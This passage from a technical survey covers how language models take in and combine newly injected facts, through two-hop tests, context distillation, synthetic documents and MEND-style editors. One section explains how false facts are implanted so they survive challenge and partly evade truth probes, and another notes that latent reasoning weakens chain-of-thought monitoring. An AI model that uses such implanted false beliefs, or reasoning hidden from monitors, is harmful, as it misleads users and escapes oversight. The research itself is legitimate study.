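The Adam Jacobson questions require only one new fact, because the model already knows which currency the United States uses. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested this kind of question by fine-tuning OLMo-7B on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asking which language people speak in John Doe's city. They ranked the right answer by probability among all the answers in the set, with 0 as the top rank. Its average rank was 9.25 before fine-tuning and 0.00 afterwards. They also tested new facts that form the second hop, such as the name of Tokyo's mayor, by asking who is mayor of the city where a certain temple stands. The average rank improved from 9.50 to 1.80.

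Balesni and colleagues extended this to 17 sets of about 20 facts each, which link invented people to real things. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and the model has to name the creator of her favourite language. Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real things. Without chain of thought, it correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions.

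That is far above chance, and the model can't have memorised these answers, because nobody had written about Nadia before. But the accuracy is still low. If all the correct answers came from cases where the model knew the older fact, it combined the facts in about three out of ten of those cases. Accuracy also varied a lot between types of fact.

It isn't obvious why a second fact learned in pretraining should help so much. Preliminary tests by Balesni and colleagues ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing as the cause. Feng and colleagues suggest that the way pretraining works explains it. A model that already knows a fact can use it to predict the fact's consequences when they appear in a text, so training on such text should build a mechanism for retrieving facts from the weights and applying them.

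They tested this by inventing a kind of consequence. They assigned each city a random animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". If OLMo-7B trained on the "dax" facts before their consequences, or on both mixed together, it could later work out the consequences of "dax" facts about new people. If the consequences came first, it was much worse at this, even though it had learned every statement equally well.

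In a further test, they added the weight change from the training on consequences to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched these new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A weight change from training on the same consequences without the facts improved it only to 8.38. So the training on consequences had taught the model something reusable rather than just a list of people and animals.

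This seems to conflict with the result for Russ and Hay, where the models also trained on facts mixed with consequences, for 450 chains. But in the animal experiment only the people were new, and the cities had already served as bridge entities in training, whereas Hay had never been the bridge in any training question. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in models trained from scratch, which scored about 1% on two-hop questions about people whom the training text had never placed in such a chain. Practice in combining facts apparently carries over much more easily to new questions about familiar bridge entities than to new bridge entities.

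### Two remedies that failed

A transformer runs through its layers once, from first to last. Suppose it looks up Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time it retrieves Hay, it has passed the layer where it could look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent this by training only layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, before training all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran these training stages twice to limit forgetting.

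The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so the order of storage can't be the only obstacle. If it were, accuracy should already have been near 50%, since facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time.

The layers do matter when one of the facts is old. Feng and colleagues froze some of OLMo-7B's layers during fine-tuning and measured the average rank of the correct answer to two-hop questions, where lower is better.

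| Frozen layers | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly in the first three cases. But it could use a fact as the first hop only if the fact was stored in the early and middle layers, and as the second hop only if it was stored in the late layers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers, so it covers both, whereas an editor like ROME probably doesn't because it changes only one layer.

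The other remedy was to reward the model for working out the bridge entity. Ordinary training checks only the final answer, so a model can satisfy it by memorising that the answer for Russ is "Showing". Balesni and colleagues added a second term to the loss,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+c\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss. The added term looks at the model's internal state after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity ("Russ's spouse"). In one version, it rewards states from which the model's own output layer would predict "Hay". In the other, it rewards states that are similar to the vector with which the model represents "Hay" as an input.

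Neither version improved the direct answers. The added loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions. The model had memorised which name to represent for each demonstrated couple rather than learning to look up spouses in general. Rewarding the bridge entity on 450 examples is therefore not enough to teach the first hop. The result doesn't show whether the model could complete the second hop if it had the right bridge entity, because it failed to find that entity on the test questions. The added loss also did not reward using the bridge entity once the model had found it.

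Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because the bridge entity plays two roles. The fact about Russ's marriage trains the model to output "Hay", while the fact about Hay's birthplace trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer a two-hop question directly, the model must use the output of the first look-up as the input to the second, but nothing in the training makes the output and input representations of "Hay" alike. With chain of thought, the model writes the name and reads it back in, which removes the mismatch.

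*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis. It argues that fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second hop needs to read it as an entity. When facts were written as entities to read, models combined them more often than they combined facts they had learned earlier. This result strongly supports the mismatch explanation, which would make the failure a flaw of ordinary fine-tuning rather than a limit of the models.

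The explanation could also account for Nadia. "Scala" appeared many times in pretraining as both an input and a prediction target, so the model may already have linked the two roles. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which mostly studies small models, suggests that pretraining creates this kind of link in large models.

### Spurious successes and spurious failures

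Balesni, Korbak and Evans concluded in the first version of *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) that language models lack a general ability to combine facts internally. That version did not include the experiment with Nadia. In the revised version of November 2025, they withdrew the general claim and warned other researchers about two opposite mistakes.

A spurious success occurs when a model answers a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" occur together in so many texts that a model could answer correctly by association. They therefore left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in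 training.

Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions about real facts that each model knew. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with the starting entity or the first relation missing. They still don't treat the remaining correct answers as proof of reasoning, since the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Results also varied widely between question categories. Without chain of thought, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% in about half of them.

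A spurious failure occurs when an artificial experiment hides an ability that the model has. The invented person Hay appears in just two facts, whereas most real entities appear in many facts and contexts during pretraining. Someone who saw only the results for the invented couples might conclude that models can't reason without writing out the steps, and that reading their chain of thought is therefore a very reliable safeguard.

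Results from later models cast further doubt on that conclusion. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Simple guessing would get less than 5% right. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, along with 34% of the three-hop questions. Some of this performance came from adding meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question, which raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain because the tester had to use a workaround to stop the model from reasoning before it answered.

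These questions rely entirely on facts from pretraining, so they provide little evidence about injected facts. The result for Russ and Hay is not spurious for someone who wants to update a model, because news often arrives as several linked facts about unfamiliar people. A model that learns those facts from separate articles is in the same position as the models in the experiment. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a model that does as well as Gemini 3 Pro on older facts.

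### Fine-tuning against retrieval

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used real news, which is closer than invented couples to what most people would use fine-tuning for. They collected Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States, which happened after the training cutoffs of their three models. They then used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write over 10,000 multi-hop questions about these events, each with four answer options.

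The researchers compared three ways of supplying the news: continued pretraining on the event descriptions, fine-tuning on questions with answers, and retrieval, which added relevant passages to the prompt. Both kinds of training used LoRA adapters.

| Model | Unmodified | Plain text | Retrieval | Questions with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
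| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the unmodified models knew very little about these events. Training on plain text added only 4 to 7 points. Training on questions added more than 50 points and beat retrieval by at least 13.

There are several reasons to doubt that the last column measures propagation, though if it does, it is the best propagation result for any fine-tuning method so far. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same 200-token passages. A training question could therefore state the same combination of facts as a test question, or even ask the same thing in other words. The two facts in a question also came from one short passage, so the model may never have had to join facts it had learned separately, which was the hard part for Russ and Hay.

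The models fine-tuned on questions also had an advantage in format. Yang and colleagues gave them a new output layer for choosing between the options, and thousands of examples to train it on. They scored the other models by the probability assigned to each answer letter, which can underrate a model that can produce the answer but has had little training on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on questions could also have taught the models to recognise how a language model words a correct option.

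The results on QASC, an older set of science questions, strengthen this suspicion. The models had probably learned much of the science in pretraining, so there was less new knowledge to inject. Training on questions still raised Mistral-7B's score from about 35% to about 80%, a gain nearly as large as on the news.

Training can improve multi-hop scores even when it supplies no useful facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on puzzles about fictional worlds, and their scores rose on five sets of questions about the real world. Rewarding models only for using the correct answer format did not have this effect, so the models trained on the puzzles had apparently become better at combining facts.

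Practice in combining facts can't fully explain the results on the 2024 news, because a model can't work out what happened at an event without information about it. The models must have learned facts about the events from the training questions, clues from the wording of the options, or both. A clean test would be to train a model on questions about half of the events and plain text about the other half, then ask it questions only about the second half. Allen-Zhu and Li used this design for their biographies, but Yang and colleagues report no such split.

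The small gain from plain text is easier to interpret as a measure of propagation, but it is also ambiguous because the study didn't check whether the models could answer one-hop questions about the events. The models may have failed to combine the facts, or they may never have learned them in a usable form, since each event description came in only one wording.

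## Experiments that vary the text a fact is taught with

Yang and colleagues' models improved far more when trained on questions about the 2024 news than on plain descriptions of it, so the form of the training text matters. Several groups have studied this by keeping a fact fixed and changing the text used to teach it. Most have a language model write more text about the fact, such as paraphrases, consequences, questions with answers or whole invented documents.

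Teaching a fact through generated documents often works very well, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a generated document mentions that Adam Jacobson grew up paying in dollars, a model that later names the currency of his native country may be recalling the document. A test can show propagation only if the training text leaves out the test's answers.

### Distilling a prompt into the weights

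Models usually draw better inferences from a fact in the prompt than from one in the weights, so a model with the fact in its prompt can act as a teacher for a copy without it. In 2023, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used this method, called context distillation, to teach models about new entities. The teacher's prompt contains a definition, such as "ChatGPT is an AI chatbot by OpenAI", and the student's prompt doesn't. Both copies process a generated continuation, such as "ChatGPT can respond to natural language questions". Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by minimising

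$$\frac{1}{T-\ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid d,c_{<j})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid c_{<j})\big).$$

Here $d$ is the definition, $c$ is a continuation of $T$ tokens, $\ell$ is the position where the entity's name ends, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. With the definition in its prompt, the teacher gives "respond" a higher probability than the student does, so training changes the student's prediction at that point. Where the definition makes no difference, the two copies give the same probabilities and the loss is zero.

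Padmanabhan and colleagues sampled five continuations per entity and used Onoe and colleagues' fill-in-the-gap test, which includes the *Dracula* example. When GPT-Neo wrote the continuations itself, its accuracy reached 61.8%, slightly above its in-context baseline of 60.0%. Its accuracy on other entities fell by 1.6 points, far less than after ordinary fine-tuning on the definition. On GPT-2 XL, self-written continuations gave 58.2%, below the 62.9% from fine-tuning on the definition alone.

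Continuations written by GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, raised the scores to 65.9% and 65.3%, above the in-context baseline on both models. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have added information that doesn't follow from the definition. The distillation loss should limit this, because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions rather than the words GPT-3.5 chose. But fine-tuning GPT-Neo on the definition and the same continuations, without distillation, gave 66.5%. So the gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from the text, while distillation mainly preserves the model's other knowledge.

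Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, tested a current version of this method on five sets of questions about long documents, including fictional patient records and company earnings reports. A larger model wrote questions about each part of a document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the document in its prompt. They then trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce Qwen's answers without the document. The average score was 24.9 with no document, 64.5 with the adapter and 73.6 with the document in the prompt. The gap was largest on the earnings reports, which require calculations, where the adapter scored 49.0 and the prompt 66.8.

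The score of 24.9 shows that Qwen didn't already know most of the material, which rules out recall from pretraining but not recall of the generated questions, some of which may resemble the test questions. Each document had its own adapter, and when Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the adapters for several retrieved passages, the score on earnings reports fell from 34.5 with one passage to 4.9 with three.

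### Questions a model writes for itself

A model can also write all of its own training text, without a second model. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested this in *New News* on 75 hypothetical news items, fifteen each from mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events. Each item has five multiple-choice questions, each with four options. For example, one mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and the model must then find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. A coding item gives a new name for a parameter in NumPy, a Python library, and the model must predict what a piece of code that uses the name will print.

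The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. As a baseline, they trained each model to state the news item when a user asked about its topic. Models with at least 3 billion parameters answered the questions well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after this training.

They then gave each model the news and had it write its own training text in one of three forms:

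- paraphrases of the news
- paragraphs about its implications
- questions with answers

For the third form, one conversation produced the questions, and a second conversation that had the news in its prompt produced reasoned answers. The model then trained on these questions and answers without the news. This is close to context distillation, except that the model learns from sampled answers rather than the teacher's full probabilities.

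Training on questions with answers worked best overall. It brought the larger models close to the in-context baseline in mathematics and coding, but left a wider gap in the other domains. In one comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases had little effect, while implications and questions both helped a lot. Paraphrases were enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, but those tested only facts that the biographies stated.

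Recall could explain part of this result. There were 1,024 short training conversations for each news item, and a model that writes hundreds of questions about addiplication will probably use small whole numbers, perhaps including 3 and 4. Park and colleagues wrote nearly all the test questions by hand, so exact overlap is less likely but still possible. Some questions in the other domains only require recall. For example, the model is trained on the news that Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and is then asked who the fastest man over that distance is.

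The plain-news baseline may also look worse than it should. By the end of training, its accuracy had almost always dropped to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required format. The reported scores use the best checkpoint from each run, which reduces this problem.

The most useful finding for anyone preparing training text is what the researchers call contextual shadowing. When they put the news item in front of each question and answer during training, the models learned almost nothing from the answers. This held for all three forms of text and all model sizes. The loss for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ changes from

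$$-\log p(a\mid q)\qquad\text{to}\qquad-\log p(a\mid n,q),$$

where $n$ is the news. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 without the news and 0.9 with it. The loss is then 4.6 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second, so there is little left to learn. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that added text helped more when they split documents into single sentences. It also suggests that a textbook chapter that defines a term and then uses it is a poor way to teach a model the term's consequences.

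### More text against better text

The simplest way to vary the text is to generate more of it, and some elaborate methods lose their advantage when simpler ones generate enough. SEAL (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes text about a passage. The model trains on this text, and its accuracy on questions about the passage is the generator's reward. The passages come from SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. SEAL generates five samples per passage. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, measured 58.2% accuracy with this setting on 974 questions about 200 passages, and 70.7% with 27 samples per passage.

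SPA, their own method, has no training stage for the generator. It applies seven fixed prompts to each passage over and over. The prompts ask for:

- key concepts
- a mind map
- implications
- questions that need critical thinking
- a case study
- a discussion between two readers
- a teacher's explanation

Tang and colleagues also compared SPA with two systems that work in stages. EntiGraph extracts the entities in a text and then writes about the relations between them. Active Reading has a model propose study strategies for each document and then applies them.

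Methods in the same column below had the same amount of generated text. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. MultiHop-RAG has questions that draw on several news articles.

| Training text | SQuAD | QuALITY | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.3% | 60.9% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – |
| Plain questions with answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – | – |
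| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 83.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 86.6% |

The SQuAD and MultiHop-RAG scores are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the QuALITY scores are for Llama-3-8B. On SQuAD, SPA practically matched the 91.4% that the model scored with the passage in its prompt, but this took 4,000 times as much text as the passages contain. SEAL scored higher than SPA when both had very little text, but its score levelled off as the amount of text grew. Its trained generator had started to produce repetitive text, samples of which compressed by a factor of 19, compared with about 4 for SPA and Active Reading.

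SPA's lead over the next-best method is small. On SQuAD, it scores one point higher than Active Reading, but removing one or more of SPA's own prompts changed the score by up to 2.7 points in either direction, with no clear pattern. The more reliable conclusion is that, with enough text, the generation method matters less than it first appeared to.

SQuAD can't show propagation, because its passages contain the answers and most generated text will repeat them. For example, a passage about a neighbourhood in Fresno includes the fact that William P. Bell designed its golf course, and several of the generated texts repeat this. Plain paraphrases, which should add no consequences, already reach 86.9%.

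SPA raised Llama's multi-hop score from 73.2% to 88.4%, but gains on these questions are only weak evidence that the models combined articles, rather than just learned them. SPA's prompts take one article at a time, so the generated text shouldn't state conclusions that require two. However, Llama's 73.2% and Qwen's 60.9% before training suggest that either the models already knew many of the answers or the answers were easy to guess. Some questions also don't need several articles in the way a two-hop question needs two facts. One lists several clues about a company that traded with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a model could probably name Alameda Research from any one of them.

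### Noise in place of new text

Generated text may help by adding content or just by preventing the model from seeing the same words in the same order each time. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, separated these two effects by adding no text at all. Each time the model trains on a sentence, their method replaces a random share of the input tokens, but the model still has to predict the original next tokens. The loss for a sentence $s$ becomes

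$$\sum_t-\log p(s_t\mid\tilde s_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the damaged version. The sentence "Michael Chen continues to lead product development" might turn into "Michael ensures continues to lead product development", with "product" still the correct word after "lead".

On documents about 24 fictitious companies, Mistral-7B scored 6.8% before training and 13.6% after ordinary continued pretraining. Random token replacements raised the score to 26.4%, and replacing tokens with a mask symbol raised it to 26.8%. In a separate comparison, ordinary training reached 22.4% on nine times as much paraphrased text and 24.5% on five times as much text from EntiGraph. Combining token noise with paraphrases worked best.

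So part of the benefit of paraphrasing doesn't depend on the paraphrases' content. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that a model trained on one fixed text attaches a fact to all the words before it. Noise makes most of those words unreliable, so the model presumably learns to rely on whatever still predicts the fact. Because this method uses no generated text, it can't accidentally add a fact's consequences to the training data. However, Pulivarthi and colleagues tested only questions about the documents' content, and even their best scores are low.

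### Background stories and multi-hop questions

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) train a model on the consequences of a new fact. A language model first turns the fact into a short news story, for example about Eleanor Sterling becoming British prime minister. The model that will learn the fact then writes multi-hop questions that depend on it, such as "Who leads the country where the Magna Carta was signed?" Finally, a teacher model answers the questions with the story in its prompt, and a student model learns to match those answers, usually without the story.

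Two comparisons help isolate the effect of the questions. Single-hop distillation uses the same stories and teacher, but its questions are only rephrased requests for the new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on the correct answers to such questions, with no teacher. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-hop questions when it answers directly and when it reasons step by step. FictBio contains realistic updates, mostly about invented office holders, and MQuAKE-CF contains altered facts from MQuAKE.

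| Training | FictBio, direct | FictBio, step by step | MQuAKE-CF, direct | MQuAKE-CF, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 0.9% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Single-hop distillation | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Multi-hop distillation | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Multi-hop distillation with reasoning | – | 89.8% | – | 83.0% |

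The largest gain of multi-hop over single-hop distillation, from 36.0% to 89.0% on MQuAKE-CF, is the easiest to explain as recall. For the altered fact that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam, the model's own training questions are about the country's capital, currency and official language. These are typical MQuAKE questions, and each fact has 30 to 40 training questions, so many of the test answers probably appeared in training. Scores stayed high when Gao and colleagues tested questions with unfamiliar wording, but such questions can still be about consequences covered in training.

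Single-hop distillation excludes this kind of recall because its training questions never mention a consequence. It still reached 36.0% on MQuAKE-CF and about 90% on FictBio. The FictBio score is less impressive than it looks because the questions come from an older benchmark that can't contain facts about invented people, so the answer is probably often the new person's name. These questions start with the older fact and end with the new one, an order in which continued pretraining also worked well on RippleEdits. The MQuAKE-CF score is therefore a better estimate of how far facts spread when the training text leaves out their consequences.

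A smaller test on FictBio uses questions that require two or three new facts. The method writes each training question about one new fact and the person involved, so most of these combinations should be new to the model. With step-by-step reasoning, multi-hop distillation answered 99.0% correctly, single-hop distillation 84.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 37.5%. With direct answers, multi-hop distillation scored 71.9% and single-hop distillation 62.5%. This is good evidence that training on the consequences of new facts helps a model use those facts in general, although the test seems to have only 32 questions, since all the scores over three runs are multiples of 1/96. The direct-answer scores are far above those of Balesni and colleagues' models, which stayed at chance on invented couples. The two results are compatible because the bridge entities here are mostly well-known countries and companies.

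The table also shows a conflict between new facts and reasoning. On MQuAKE-CF, the model trained on final answers scored 89.0% when it answered directly but only 43.6% when it reasoned step by step. In one case it correctly recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj, then called this fictional and went back to what it had learned before. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers largely solved this problem. But on FictBio, where the facts are plausible, the same training lowered the score on questions with several new facts from 99.0% to 58.3%, because the model copied irrelevant steps from its training examples.

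When the researchers replaced the stories with bare statements, models recalled the facts less well and used them less often. When its prompt contained a bare statement, the teacher sometimes wrote remarks such as "The user wants me to use their provided fact", and the student learned to treat the fact as an instruction that applied to only one conversation.

### Documents that treat a false fact as true

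Synthetic document fine-tuning varies the text further by teaching a fact through many kinds of invented document. Slocum and colleagues begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and possible implications. A language model plans types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then plans and writes individual documents, and criticises and revises each one. The researchers mix the 40,000 resulting documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a marker at the start of each generated document because otherwise the trained model tends to mention the fact in unrelated answers.

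They implanted 24 false facts, grouped into four levels of plausibility, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the method with AlphaEdit and with the most persuasive of 20 prompts. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence edits.

| Kind of fact | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Well, and no probe could tell it from a true fact |
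| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Well, and probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly well, but probes usually detected it |
| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Poorly under challenge, and probes usually detected it |

The researchers measured how far each fact generalised using practical tasks, questions about indirect effects and rough numerical estimates, like those described earlier for the cake that bakes at 450 °F. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the scores exclude unclear answers. Models with the fact in their prompt and models trained on documents both used most of the facts in all three kinds of test. For instance, after training on the false law of gravity,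 a model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use the facts.

The methods differed more when the models were challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In others, they had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or argue for four turns with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions. Models trained on documents, unlike prompted models, usually kept the fact, and they argued back with details from the invented background. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference in tests on Qwen3-32B. However, the model taught a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated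 it.

The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal states. An ordinary probe, which learns to separate true from false general knowledge, classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. This test is weak because facts that appeared only in the prompt also passed it. A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together, plus 20 topics on which the model had no extra training. The researchers trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. This probe identified most of the false facts and missed only the plausible ones in the first two rows of the table. The model may still believe the facts that the probe identified as false. The generated documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that difference.

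These experiments don't rule out that the model is recalling consequences stated in its training documents. The original descriptions include implications, and among 40,000 documents about hot cake ovens, some very likely discuss bakery safety or worn-out equipment. Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents spread a fact much better than paraphrases of the description did, but diverse documents can also mention more consequences. Pure recall is less plausible when the model applies the fact in working code, because that is a different task from reading about it. A direct test would remove every mention of a chosen consequence, such as maintenance costs, from the training documents and then ask the model about it.

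Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-based version comes closer to excluding recall. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put new facts there. The model had read no documents about these facts, so it had to work out any consequences itself. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 65% for 100 training facts and 9% for the original model. On indirect effects and rough estimates, it came close to models trained on documents about each fact, except for events after the training cutoff.

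This shows that a model can produce such consequences without having read them, but the new fact was in the prompt and not in the weights. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the prompted model also gave up the fact more often than models trained on documents about it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt reduced this gap but didn't eliminate it.

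## Trained editors tested on unseen entities and unseen relations

Generating thousands of documents for every new fact takes a lot of computation. ROME's fixed formula takes much less, but the facts it injects don't generalise very far. A trained editor does most of its computation in advance. Researchers train a hypernetwork on thousands of example facts, and it can then turn a new fact into a weight change in a few seconds. But it may have learned to handle only the entities and relations in its examples. Liu, Durrett and Choi built Controlled RippleEdit, the test set that includes Adam Jacobson, to test this. Their editor, PropMEND, is a modified version of MEND.

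### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains a hypernetwork to turn the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a better weight change. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning on a single example, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer "Boris Johnson", tends to overfit. The model may still answer "Who is the UK PM?" incorrectly or change its answers to unrelated questions.

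The difficulty is size. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient with 100 million entries. Even a simple linear map from that gradient to a new weight change could need trillions of weights. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of the gradient. For one token, the matrix $W$ turns an input vector $u$ into $y=Wu$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $y$. Since $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}u_j$, the chain rule gives

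$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i u_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L=\delta u^{T}.$$

The gradient for one token is therefore the outer product of two vectors, and 20,000 numbers determine all 100 million entries. For a whole sentence, the gradient is a sum of these products, one for each token.

The hypernetwork takes $u$ and $\delta$ for one token and outputs a new pair, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

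$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\sum_t\tilde\delta_t\tilde u_t^{T},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size learned for each layer. For any later input $k$, this gives

$$\tilde Wk=Wk-\alpha\sum_t(\tilde u_t\cdot k)\,\tilde\delta_t.$$

Each token of the fact adds a fixed vector, scaled by how closely $k$ matches $\tilde u_t$. ROME's edit has the same form with a single term. The hypernetwork controls which inputs trigger the edit by changing $\tilde u$, and what the edit adds by changing $\tilde\delta$. It could weaken the contribution of a common word like "is", which would otherwise affect many unrelated sentences.

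The hypernetwork is small, with one hidden layer, and starts by returning its inputs unchanged apart from rescaling. Meta-training therefore begins close to ordinary gradient steps and improves on them. The rescaling matters because $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. In a test on a small GPT-2 model, 86% of edits succeeded with the full design, 27% without that starting point and 2% without the rescaling.

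Meta-training has two nested loops. The inner loop takes a question $x$ and its new answer $y$, computes the gradient of $-\log p_W(y\mid x)$, transforms it and edits the model. The outer loop tests the edited model and adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise

$$0.1\,\big[-\log p_{\tilde W}(y\mid x')\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

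Here $x'$ is a rewording of the question and $x_{\text{loc}}$ is a randomly chosen unrelated input. The first term rewards the new answer to the rewording, and the second penalises changes to other predictions. The language model returns to its original weights before the next example, so only the editor accumulates changes during training.

MEND's advantage over fine-tuning depended on the model. On T5-XL, a question-answering model with 2.8 billion weights, MEND averaged 88% on edited questions and their rewordings, compared with 58% for fine-tuning. On a version with 11 billion weights, MEND scored 89% and fine-tuning 87%.

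Neither term of the loss rewards propagation. Mitchell and colleagues recognised that their tests did not measure it either, because the tests used rewordings and did not check implied facts, such as whether Boris Johnson is a private citizen. They also found that edits could spread too far. After an edit naming Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president. They suggest that the editor does not learn to avoid such mistakes because random unrelated inputs are too easy.

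### What PropMEND changes

PropMEND keeps MEND's hypernetwork but computes the gradient from plain text. For a fact written as text $f$, the inner loss is the usual next-token loss over every token:

$$-\sum_t\log p_W(f_t\mid f_{<t}).$$

The fact can therefore be a short story, with no need to split it into questions and answers. In one story, Elizabeth Ruiz was born in Kenya, spent most of her adult life in Malaysia and retired to Egypt.

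The outer loop then asks about consequences. For a propagation question $q$ with answer $a$, the loss is

$$0.1\,\big[-\log p_{\tilde W}(a\mid q)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

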